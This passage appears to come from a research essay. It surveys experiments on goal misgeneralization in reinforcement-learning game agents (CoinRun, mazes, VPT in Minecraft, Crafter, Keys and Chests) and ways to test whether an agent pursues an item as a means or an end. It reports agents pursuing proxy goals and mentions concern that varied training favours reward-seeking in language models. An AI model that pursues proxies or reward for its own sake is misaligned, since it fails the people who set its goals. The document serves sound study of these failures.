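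Langosco and colleagues trained a memoryless agent with PPO, by default on 100,000 levels, and it learned to reach the end of the level reliably. To separate the coin from the end of the level, they then tested the agent with the coin placed at random in another spot that the player could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end, still avoiding obstacles. The result has become a standard example of a system that does the right thing for the wrong reason, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite it as one in their work on reward-seeking in language models.

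An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. The agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts. So it seems to have been slightly drawn to the coin, though far less than to the end of the level.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the tendency to run past the coin, and randomizing it in more levels reduced the tendency further. The researchers counted episodes in which the agent died or got stuck separately, so that they would not mistake clumsiness for a different goal. The agents trained with random coins also serve as a partial capability control for the original agent, because they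 show that this kind of network can learn to find a coin anywhere in a level, although not that the original agent had learned to.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was trying to run right or to reach the end wall, which is tall and always stands beside the coin. They made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and continued to the right. An agent trying to reach the wall would have stopped there.

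The network's estimate of future reward favoured a different goal from the one the policy pursued. PPO trains this value estimate alongside the policy and uses it during training to judge whether actions went better or worse than expected. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall and fell as the agent walked through. If the policy had been pursuing the highest estimated value, the agent would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

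Numbers read from the network, such as value estimates, are not a substitute for behavioural tests. In Crafter, a value estimate that rises when a cow comes into view would show that the network associates cows with reward, but not that the policy is aimed at reaching them.

Running right is a fairly simple goal. A few reactions, such as "path clear, so move right" and "obstacle ahead, so jump", could produce the same behaviour without anything worth calling a drive. The CoinRun result rules out a memorized sequence, because the levels were new. It also rules out reliable pursuit of the coin, but not a routine of triggered reactions like these.

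### Cheese in the corner and a yellow gem

The same researchers' maze experiments are harder to explain with a few reactions. In the Procgen game Maze, a mouse must find cheese. The program generates each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two points. The route to the upper right corner may therefore start down or to the left, and a mouse that only moved up and right would end up in a dead end.

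During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random in new mazes, the agent ignored it and navigated to the corner.

They also trained agents with the cheese at random positions inside a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's position perfectly. One possible reason is that heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese in most training mazes, so learning to look for the cheese brings only a modest benefit.

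In the second maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. At test, the maze instead contained a yellow gem, which shared only the target's colour, and a red diagonal line, which shared only its shape. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

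Neither choice was a mistake by the standard of the agent's training, because training never required it to tell colour from shape. Whether the preference for yellow counts as success or goal misgeneralization depends on whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines. A tester who finds that an agent "goes for food" should therefore check which feature of the food attracts it. Crafter's ripe plants and cows look quite different, so an agent that seeks out both when hungry is unlikely to be following a single colour or shape.

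### Why the wrong destination is evidence

A mouse that reaches the wrong corner without a wrong turn has failed at its task but shown a good deal of skill. If the route has 20 forks with two options at each, a mouse choosing at random would manage this about once in a million attempts. If an agent does it in one new maze after another, the corner must somehow help determine its moves.

Getting stuck carries no such information. A memorized sequence gets stuck in a new maze, and so does a routine whose cue is missing. An agent with a strong drive for cheese gets stuck too if it has never learned to handle long corridors. Langosco and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an agent that has learned a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. If they move the goal and the agent travels reliably to the old location, the agent has kept its skill and is pursuing the wrong place. If they move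 the start and the agent wanders at random until it happens on its old path, it had only memorized the path. (They also compute how probable each kind of path is with and without a goal, and the calculation separates the two cases in the same way.)

The argument works only if the tester names the destination beforehand. Otherwise, someone who watches a confused agent for long enough will find a "goal" that fits where it stopped. The permeable wall is a good model because the two candidate goals led to different predictions before the agent set out.

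For the hungry Crafter agent, the equivalent of the moved coin is a cow in an unusual place. Crafter's cows live on grassland, so "go to the grass when food is low" would have worked nearly as well in training as "go to a cow". A tester could put an empty meadow on one side of the agent and a cow on a strip of sand on the other, both in view and equally far away. An agent that walks round a lake to reach the empty meadow is competently pursuing grass. If it reaches the cow from many starting points and round different obstacles, it isn't pursuing grass, but it could still be following a routine triggered by the sight of a cow.

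### What varied training favours

Procgen and the moved-coin experiment both show that what an agent learns depends on the kind of variety in its training. More layouts made memorization a poor strategy, but they did not make the agent look for the coin, because running right worked equally well on all of them. Adding a small number of levels where running right failed had a large effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts more generally that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Its researchers are concerned that seeking reward for its own sake is one such strategy.

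Suppose training divides its episodes equally among 1,000 games. A trick that works in only one game can earn reward in a thousandth of the episodes, while a strategy that works in every game can earn reward in all of them. The general strategy can therefore come to dominate even if it starts out much rarer than the tricks. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, proposes a similar hypothesis. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

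Both works are about models that can reason about reward, which the Crafter agents can't do. For a Crafter agent, a strategy that works across environments might be "keep the food level up by any available means". If the prediction carries over, agents trained in varied worlds should be more likely to have drives, and agents trained in uniform worlds more likely to have routines. Researchers could check this by training one group in worlds where cows are always plentiful and another in worlds where the only food may be cows or plants, and is sometimes behind a wall. They would then need to test both groups on a food problem that neither had met before. Otherwise, the second group might do better just from having practised more routines.

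### Players that may know the walkthrough

Language models can also play games, by reading a description or an image of the situation and writing their next action. Instead of a sequence of actions, a model may have memorized general instructions, such as how to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft, from guides on the web before it ever plays. Changing the seed hardly tests for this, because the recipes are the same in every world. A model that follows a guide can also respond sensibly to the terrain at each step, and would pass the sticky-action test too.

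Here the tester has to change the rules. In a modified Minecraft, a pickaxe might need clay instead of sticks, or only a shovel might break stone. A model that keeps collecting sticks after they have repeatedly failed to work is relying on the guide. A model that examines the failure, tries other materials and then gathers clay is working out the route for itself. Both models should first attempt the task with the new recipe in the instructions. This controls for capability, because a model that still fails may be unable to find clay or use the crafting table.

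Changing the recipes still leaves much of the old game in place. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle games, avoids this problem by using unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could solve all of the environments when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, while the leading models scored under 1 percent.

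Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's verified result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The 30-point difference between Astra's scores illustrates that these tests measure a model together with the software around it, which may, for example, keep notes for the model.

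Scores this high on unfamiliar games are strong evidence that the models can play without a memorized walkthrough, although a model that replays a level it has already solved can repeat the same actions. The scores are not evidence of an instrumental drive. A model may fetch a key only because the key opens a door, or because it learned from many other games that keys are worth collecting, and it can win in both cases.

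## Supplying the item in advance or removing the final goal

An agent may fetch a key to open a door, or because fetching keys has usually led to reward. A tester can put the key in the agent's inventory at the start and see whether it still looks for one, or remove the door and see whether it still fetches the key. The same two changes apply in a survival game where the agent collects logs and makes three pickaxes to get a diamond.

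### When the agent already has the item

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on the first change, supplying the item in advance. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would suit it just as well once that outcome was guaranteed. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't water them if they were sure to grow anyway. A coffee-fetching robot gets beans, but it would skip that step if the beans were already there. It therefore intends to get the beans, though only for the sake of the coffee.

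The formal version compares two policies:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcome fixed]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ is an alternative, U is the agent's total utility, and the fixed outcome is the one π would have produced. If π̂ does at least as well as π when that outcome is supplied, the agent chose π because of the outcome. A further condition requires the smallest set of outcomes that makes this true, so that side effects don't count as intended.

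Nobody can directly observe a game agent's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that is optimal under every such intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. Trained game agents fall well short of those conditions, and almost any agent that adapts would satisfy the behavioural version. For example, the routine "tree in view, no wood in the inventory strip, so chop" would count as intending to get wood, because it stops when a tester adds wood to the strip.

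One of their examples, with the language model GPT-4, has a different flaw. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. GPT-4 probably refused because the extra sentence made the request look worse.

A supplied item can carry unwanted information in Crafter too. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a memoryless PPO agent in Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter. They took an early and a late observation from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped their inventories. In 89 percent of the pairs, the late inventory lowered the network's estimate of future reward in both scenes. For such an agent, having a pickaxe also signals that the reward for making one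 has already been earned. If an agent with a supplied pickaxe doesn't make another, it may be responding to that signal rather than to having the tool.

The amount supplied also matters, because wood goes into tables, pickaxes and swords. An agent that starts with just enough for a table and still chops may be getting wood for the pickaxe. If it starts with plenty of wood, an agent that collects wood as a means to crafting should go straight to making the table. An agent replaying a memorized sequence would still walk to the first tree, and so would one that has simply learned to chop whenever a tree is in view.

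Supplying the item in advance makes it harder to tell whether the agent treats the item as a means or an end. An agent that makes pickaxes for their own sake may also move on when it starts with one, because it already has what it wanted.

### VPT with logs in hand

Jucys and colleagues tried several such starts with VPT. Its normal opening is very regular. It goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and begins crafting. VPT takes 3 to 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe but remembers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, so it must get most of its information about its progress from the screen. The researchers wondered whether it switches from chopping to the crafting table because of the time spent chopping or because it sees the top log from below.

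The researchers gave VPT enough logs for a crafting table at the start of each episode. In most episodes, it crafted with the logs and carried on with the task. On the first try, before recording began, it ran around, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went off to find trees, as if it couldn't begin without its usual routine. The researchers then needed over 500 episodes to capture this behaviour on video.

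If VPT dropped its logs in 1 percent of episodes, the chance of having to wait 500 episodes to see it would be below 1 percent, so the true rate is probably lower. The 500 episodes are decent evidence that VPT doesn't have to perform its opening, which counts against a fixed sequence and any routine that ignores the inventory. But they don't distinguish a drive for tools from a routine of crafting whenever there are logs in the inventory.

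Even the two odd episodes may have little to do with habit. Once VPT has dropped the logs and its inventory is empty, it is back in its ordinary starting position, where all the explanations predict that it will look for a tree. Only the drop itself needs explaining, and it could have been a slip, because VPT picks its actions at random from the probabilities its network assigns and so will occasionally make an unlikely mouse movement.

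### A tree, a diamond and a villager

In another test, Jucys and colleagues gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. A diamond gives about 20 times as much reward as a log. VPT chose the tree in the first rollout and the ore in the second. This result is compatible with VPT choosing the ore anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent of the time, so we can infer almost nothing about its preference.

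VPT's choice between the tree and the diamond would be hard to interpret even with more rollouts. Its training also rewarded logs, and a diamond pickaxe requires sticks and a crafting table as well as diamonds. An agent pursuing the pickaxe therefore needs the tree anyway, and the order hardly matters because, with VPT's discount factor, a delay of 100 steps reduces the value of the diamond's reward by about a tenth. A better test would give VPT all the wood it could need before offering the same choice.

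The villager test supplies a false cue instead of an item. The researchers first looked for villagers already standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked them but stopped when they ran away. So the researchers fenced a villager in with four invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above him. In roughly 30 percent of episodes, VPT punched him to death, which takes about 20 punches and yields no wood.

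When VPT had to choose between two such villagers, it went to each about half the time in roughly 100 rollouts. In a few it ran past both towards real trees, and in one it turned round and left. These samples are large enough to show that the attacks are not due to chance. The attacks are consistent with a routine that can be triggered by anything that looks like a trunk under leaves.

But an agent with a real drive for wood would also attack a villager if it mistook him for a tree. How long it kept attacking without getting a log would be more informative than the attack itself. In one recording, VPT punched a villager for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped the logs above him.

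Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It could equally be a mistake of recognition, with wood as the goal throughout. The network did not treat the villager quite like a trunk, however. Facing a real tree, VPT often attacks with a probability above 99.99 percent. In a preliminary trial, the researchers blocked every attack with a probability below 99 percent, and VPT left the villager alone and chopped a tree. (It then got stuck trying to dig through grass.)

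The researchers present these interventions as anecdotes. They compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat" because they studied one trained network, and a second training run might have produced different habits. Larger samples are practical, though, since a rollout takes about 15 minutes of processor time. A hundred rollouts would take about a day and would measure a 50 percent preference to within 10 percentage points.

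### The last step without the earlier ones

Supplying materials can also work as a capability control. *CrafterDojo* (2025) introduces C-Steve-1, a Crafter agent that follows written instructions, and tests whether it can make six items when given the ingredients, such as three wood and one stone for a stone sword. The agent had ten steps to make each item and succeeded in nearly all of the 100 episodes per task.

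The agent then started with nothing and was told only the final item. It made an iron pickaxe in none of 100 episodes and an iron sword in none, and it found a diamond in one. When a simple planning program gave it the intermediate steps as separate instructions, it made the pickaxe in 44 percent of episodes and the sword in 46 percent.

C-Steve-1 can carry out many of the steps, but when told to make a pickaxe, it does not gather the materials it needs. The researchers expected this because they had trained the agent on short segments that end at the next event. An agent that treated materials as a means to the pickaxe should have done much better without the planner. The planner raised success on the diamond task to only 7 percent, so part of the failure on that task is a lack of skill.

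### Reward and value

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, make the difference between a means and an end exact. The reward r(s) of a state is what being there is worth in itself. Its value V(s) also counts what the state leads to:

V(s) = expected sum of (rₜ − r\*), starting from s and acting optimally

where rₜ is the reward at step t and r\* is the best average reward per step that any policy can achieve. An end has high reward. A means can have low reward and high value.

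The example has three states, which can stand for wandering, making a pickaxe and mining a diamond. Their rewards are 0, −1 and M, respectively. In the first two states, the agent can stay or try to move on. Each attempt to leave the wandering state succeeds with only a small probability ε. After mining the diamond, the agent returns to wandering.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the best policy always moves on and earns an average of 0.19 per step. The pickaxe state has a reward 1 point lower than wandering, but its value is 18.6 points higher, entirely because of the diamond. If M falls to 0, the best policy is to keep wandering, and the value of the pickaxe state drops to 1 point below that of wandering. An agent that values the pickaxe only as a means to the diamond will stop making pickaxes once it knows about the change.

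Now suppose the agent maximizes a slightly wrong reward r̂, which gives 1 for being in the pickaxe state. Under r̂, staying there yields 1 per step, while going on to the diamond yields an average of only 0.21. The agent therefore stays at the pickaxe forever, whether or not the diamond is removed, and its true reward is −1 at every step.

Marklund and colleagues call this conflation and measure its degree β by

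c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

where c is a positive number and k any constant, because rescaling or shifting a reward doesn't change which policy is best. With the numbers above, a β of just over 6 percent is enough to trap the agent. They prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

People often choose a thing for what it leads to, but an algorithm that learns rewards from their choices can treat it as rewarding in itself. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. Crafter and Minecraft agents are also rewarded for tools that are only means to a goal, but this doesn't cause endless loops of this kind because each item is rewarded only once or up to a quota.

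A frozen agent doesn't recalculate values when the diamond is removed. Unless it can detect the removal and has learned to respond to such changes, it will keep making the pickaxe. The pickaxe will then look like a final goal, even if the agent learned to make it as a means of getting the diamond.

### Three ways to remove the final goal

A tester can take the diamonds off the map, change the rules so that an iron pickaxe no longer mines them, or continue training without rewarding diamonds. The table shows whether an agent whose original training rewarded only diamonds should still make an iron pickaxe in each case.

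| Explanation | No diamonds on the map | Pickaxe no longer mines diamonds | Diamonds stop paying, training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized sequence | yes | yes | yes, then fades |
| Triggered routine | yes | yes | yes, then fades |
| Subgoal held as a means | until it can tell that the diamonds are gone | until it can tell that the pickaxe is useless | yes, then fades |
| Subgoal held for its own sake | yes | yes | yes, but may fade more slowly |

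Removing the diamonds is the easiest of the three and often the least informative. A Crafter agent sees only a small part of the map and diamonds are rare, so it spends most of a normal episode with none in view. A memoryless agent can't distinguish a map without diamonds from one where it hasn't found them yet. It should keep making pickaxes under all four explanations, so seeing it do so doesn't help the tester choose between them.

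With the second method, the agent can at least notice that striking the diamond does nothing. But it has already made the pickaxe by then, so the tester has to watch what it does next, for instance by taking the pickaxe away and seeing whether it makes another. A memoryless agent will have forgotten the failure by the time the pickaxe is taken away.

Removing an object can also have no effect because the agent was never pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with an invisible coin, which the agent could still collect by running into it. The agent trained with coins only at the end of the level earned almost the same reward as it did when the coin was visible. Here the lack of change is evidence that the agent was not pursuing the coin, because the same kind of network can learn to find a visible one.

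An agent can also observe the change and still fail to adapt. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and received its last reward as part of its observation. In training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties. The agent could observe these penalties, but training had given it no reason to use them to decide whether to follow its partner.

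Ending the reward for the diamond while training continues doesn't depend on what the agent can see. PPO's value estimate stays too high for a while after the change, so the actions that used to lead to the diamond turn out worse than expected, and PPO makes them less likely. This happens whatever the reason for the behaviour, so a decline alone can't show that the behaviour was a means to the diamond. At most, the speed of the decline might show this, but it depends on how long the agent has practised.

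*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) includes a test of the effect of practice. A simulated agent chooses between pressing a lever, which has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1, and leisure, which always gives 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stops giving rewards. The agent keeps learning for another 750 trials, and the researchers measure how often it still presses the lever.

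### Shields after the monsters are gone

Monster Gridworld, which Shah and colleagues built, avoids several of these problems. The agent moves on a fully visible grid of 14 by 14 cells, which starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it, unless the agent is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and one shield disappear. It can carry up to ten shields. Monsters chase the agent, and each turn they have a 20 percent chance of moving twice, so the agent can't simply outrun them.

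Shields never give a reward. They are useful only while there are monsters, so the best policy is to focus on shields until the monsters are gone and then on apples.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length. They discarded the best and worst runs for each length and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on these steps earns nearly the same reward whether it always prefers shields or prefers them only when monsters are present.

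In the long test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters before the episode ended. The agents trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields, and got fewer apples as a result. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour lay between the two preferences. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random, which occasionally steps on one by accident.

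This is the clearest published case of a game agent that keeps gathering an item after it stops being useful. The agents could see that there were no monsters left, and they collected shields far too efficiently to have been confused. A memorized sequence can't explain this, since the monsters' moves vary and the test ran 175 steps beyond anything in training. A purely instrumental drive to collect shields would have faded if it responded to the absence of monsters.

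The remaining explanations are a drive for shields for their own sake and the routine "shield nearby, so take it". Monster Gridworld can't separate them, because an agent gets a shield by walking onto it. The tester would have to put shields where the usual approach fails, as with the plant behind the wall. Shah and colleagues don't claim to separate the two explanations. They define an agent as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing a task well, whether or not the network represents the goal.

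The agents trained on 100 steps passed the test, but their training episodes had included stretches without monsters, when going for apples earned more reward than going for shields. They may have learned what shields are for, or just a second routine of going for apples when there are no monsters. Testing them where shields are useless for a new reason, such as when the monsters are trapped behind a wall, would help to distinguish these explanations.

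### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, still picks up a key when it doesn't need one to reach its goal. The model saw a small maze as text and chose one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When there was no door, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs.

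The fall from 100 to 17 percent is roughly what one would expect if the model treated getting the key as a means to an end. The model could see the whole maze, so the missing door was visible from the first step. The remaining 17 percent is harder to interpret, because the prompt's explanation of keys and doors may have hinted that the model should fetch the key, and the model picked up the key automatically whenever it stepped on that cell. But 75 percent of the model's steps off the shortest route led towards the key, so it seemed to be attracted to the key.

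In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It had not learned the maze through reward, so its tendency to pick up keys probably came from text, where keys usually matter. The result can't be generalized to an agent like DreamerV3.

*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) describes a similar change, made by a game update while an agent was still learning to play a game in which the player collects cards. One card, Forgotten Ritual, originally worked by itself, and the agent took it in three out of four opportunities. After the update, the card needed a partner card. The rate at which the agent took it halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero.

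The agent did not learn to collect the card's partner, which would have made the card useful again. Agents in this study recognized when a card's condition was met, but did not take the earlier step needed to meet it. The researchers then forced an agent, in half of its training games, to take every card of one family that it was offered. With those cards in hand, it could learn how they depended on each other. So an agent may fail to pursue a means because the first step brings no benefit until later steps follow, and it never reaches those steps by itself.

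### The diamond nobody has taken away

No published experiment seems to have removed the diamond or its reward from Crafter, Craftax or Minecraft and then measured whether a trained agent still makes the pickaxe.

The closest test is by Naderi and colleagues, who edited what their Crafter agent saw just before it mined its first diamond. They replaced every visible diamond with stone, removed the iron pickaxe from the inventory, did both, or did neither. In 95.6 percent of 3,483 scenes, the network's estimate of future reward was highest when the diamond and the pickaxe were both present. The network had therefore learned that the two are worth more together. But the researchers measured only this estimate, not the agent's actions, and in CoinRun the estimate and the agent's behaviour pointed to different goals.

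Crafter also removes its final goal once the agent reaches it, because finding a diamond is rewarded only once per episode. Naderi and colleagues' agent found a diamond in 35 percent of 10,000 episodes. It ended 78 percent of those episodes by walking into lava, compared with 64 percent of the episodes without a diamond. Just before it walked into lava, its food, water or energy was nearly always at 2 or below.

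This behaviour makes sense given the rewards. This agent lost points when its health dropped but not when it died in lava, so when there is little left to earn, ending the episode can be better than going hungry. An agent that pursued food for its own sake should have gone to eat, so the result is consistent with the agent using food as a means. It is also consistent with a learned reaction to low supplies and a full inventory. The 14-point difference may be partly due to the agent's location, since diamonds and lava both occur in the mountains. When the researchers trained another agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, it did not walk into lava, and it found diamonds more often.

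The existing Crafter and Minecraft agents would be poor subjects for a removal experiment, because their training rewarded the iron pickaxe directly. Training an agent with a reward only for the diamond would avoid this problem, but such agents hardly learn. *ARM-FM* (2025) describes such a task in Craftium, an open world modelled on Minecraft, where PPO made negligible progress. PPO learned the whole chain once the researchers added rewards for the intermediate steps, but then the agent was again being rewarded directly for those steps. A shorter chain, like the one from keys to chests in the maze of Langosco and colleagues, is easier to learn from its final reward alone.

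## Offering more than the agent can use

If an agent keeps gathering something after it has enough, that on its own is weak evidence that it wants the thing for its own sake, because other kinds of agent hoard too. An agent with the routine "tree in view, so chop" fills its inventory in any forest because trees keep coming into view. An agent that treats wood as a means may also fill its inventory, in case it needs more later and finds no trees nearby.

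Stocking up can be the right choice even when the agent will probably never use the extra items. Suppose one more log takes 2 steps to chop now, coming back for a missing log would take 50, and the agent has a 10 percent chance of needing it. Having the extra log saves 5 steps on average, more than the 2 it takes to chop, so a good planner takes it. The planner should stop only when the chance of needing another log falls below 4 percent.

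A better test offers items that take effort to collect and that the agent can tell are useless. A planner should ignore them, but a memorized routine may still lead the agent to them. The tester therefore has to put some of the items where the practised approach fails, as with the plant behind the wall. Only an agent that pursues the items for their own sake should fetch those.

### Keys and Chests

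Matthew Barnett proposed a game for this purpose in 2019. An agent would train in mazes with few keys and many chests, and would get a reward for each chest it opened. An agent that only chased keys would do well there, because it would run into plenty of chests on the way. Barnett then wanted to put the agent in mazes with many keys and few chests to see whether it kept chasing keys. He compared this to people's appetite for calories, which were scarce when the appetite evolved and are now plentiful. To judge the outcome, he suggested comparing the agent with two hand-written programs, one optimal at collecting keys and the other at opening chests.

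Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, one of the Procgen games. The agent picks up a key by walking onto it. If it walks onto a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless.

In the test, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent holds, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures while there were still chests to open.

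A memorized sequence can't explain the key collecting, because the mazes are procedurally generated. A planner that understood the game would have gone to the chests once it had enough keys to open them. The key collecting could still come from a drive for keys for their own sake or from a routine of approaching any key in view, the same two explanations that remain for the shields in Monster Gridworld.

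The agent's pursuit of the pictures fits a memorized routine slightly better than a drive for keys, since the pictures showed keys it already had. But an agent with a real drive for keys could also mistake the pictures for keys lying in the maze. Training would have done little to correct this mistake, because an agent surrounded by chests seldom carries several keys at once.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to chase keys partly because it came across keys more often than it got a reward. They describe its behaviour in words and plot its reward, which was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but they don't report how many surplus keys it collected. Reward is a poor substitute for that count because an agent that kept getting lost would also get less reward.

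### Levels that separate keys from chests

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. They also gave a formal definition of a distinguishing level. Let R be the true goal, here opening chests, and let R̃ be a proxy that rewards keys as well as chests. V(π, θ) is the discounted true reward that policy π can expect in level θ. The level distinguishes the two goals by an amount C if at least one policy π that is optimal for the proxy R̃ satisfies

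V(π, θ) < max V(π′, θ) − C

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. In such a level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall more than C short of the best possible true reward. If every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, the level is non-distinguishing. Training on it then gives the agent no reason to give up the proxy.

This definition counts only differences that reduce reward, so it excludes some levels that a tester can still learn from. The language model's maze, which has two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, is formally non-distinguishing because taking the key doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Yet an agent that nearly always chose the route with the key would clearly be attracted to keys.

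Abdel Sadek and colleagues used levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. The first kind is roughly non-distinguishing, because an agent that pursues keys soon runs out of them and turns to the chests. The second is mostly distinguishing, because fetching every key delays opening the chests. In both, the agent can open at most three chests, and the episode ends when it has opened three or after 128 steps. The agent sees the whole maze and its own inventory, so it doesn't need to stock up in case keys run out.

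The researchers varied the share of key-rich levels in training from none to all, then tested the agents on key-rich levels. They compared a standard method, which draws training levels at random, with methods that search for levels where the agent has high regret. Regret is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret in key-rich levels, so the regret-based methods should find these levels and train the agent on them more often.

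With random sampling, the agents kept prioritizing keys until about 10 percent of the training levels were key-rich. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin in just 2 percent of levels was enough to make a large difference.

The results of the search methods depended on how they calculated regret:

- With exact regret, the best method produced agents that went for the chests at every share above zero, down to one key-rich level in 100,000. This method, ACCEL, stores high-regret levels and makes edited copies of them. It relied on a solver that computes the best possible reward by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests.
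- With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than random sampling. The estimate takes the best result the agent has ever had in a level as the best possible one. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely does well by luck, so the estimate is too low and the search overlooks the key-rich levels.
- A simpler search method, which stores levels but doesn't edit them, was also misled by estimated regret, though less badly than ACCEL.

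When training included no key-rich levels, searching for high-regret levels could help only if the edits were allowed to change the numbers of keys and chests.

All the agents except the few trained only on key-rich levels did well on the capability control, which used levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. The researchers measured over-collection by the average number of keys in the inventory during the test. This average was higher for agents that earned less from chests, as one would expect if they were spending their time collecting keys.

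The average is a rough measure, however. An agent that picks up four keys early and then can't find its way to a chest will hold them for the rest of the episode, so it will appear greedier than one that collects nine keys just before time runs out.

### Counting the surplus and pricing a detour

Counting pickups avoids this problem. If the agent picks up n keys in a level where it can reach c chests, its surplus is n − c, or zero if n is smaller than c. Some of this surplus is accidental, because the agent picks up any key it walks over. The tester therefore subtracts b, the surplus that an agent indifferent to spare keys would pick up in passing:

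excess = max(0, n − c) − b

Suppose the agent picks up 9 keys in a level with 10 keys and 3 chests. Its surplus is 6. If the fastest route that opens all three chests crosses one spare key, b is 1 and the excess is 5. A solver like the one for exact regret can find this route.

The fastest route is a fair baseline only for a skilled agent, because a clumsy one covers more ground and walks over more keys by accident. The tester can measure this by making the spare keys invisible and counting how many the same agent still picks up, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin in CoinRun. If this number is larger than b, the tester should subtract it instead of b.

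Collecting the extra keys should also require a substantial detour, because a key one step off the route barely delays later rewards. A detour of d steps multiplies the value of a later reward by γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a 20-step detour reduces a chest's value by about 18 percent (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

This gives a way to estimate how much the agent values a useless key. Suppose it is standing next to the last chest with a key in its inventory, and a spare key lies 10 steps away in the other direction. Opening the chest now is worth 1. If a spare key is worth v to the agent, fetching it first is worth

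0.99¹⁰v + 0.99²⁰ = 0.90v + 0.82

The detour is worthwhile only if v is at least 0.20. An agent that regularly makes the trip is acting as if a useless key were worth at least a fifth of a chest. The tester can estimate v more closely by moving the key further away until the agent leaves it. This assumes that the agent weighs the key against the chest. An agent following a routine may walk any distance to a key in view, in which case the estimate of v keeps rising but doesn't measure how much the agent values the key.

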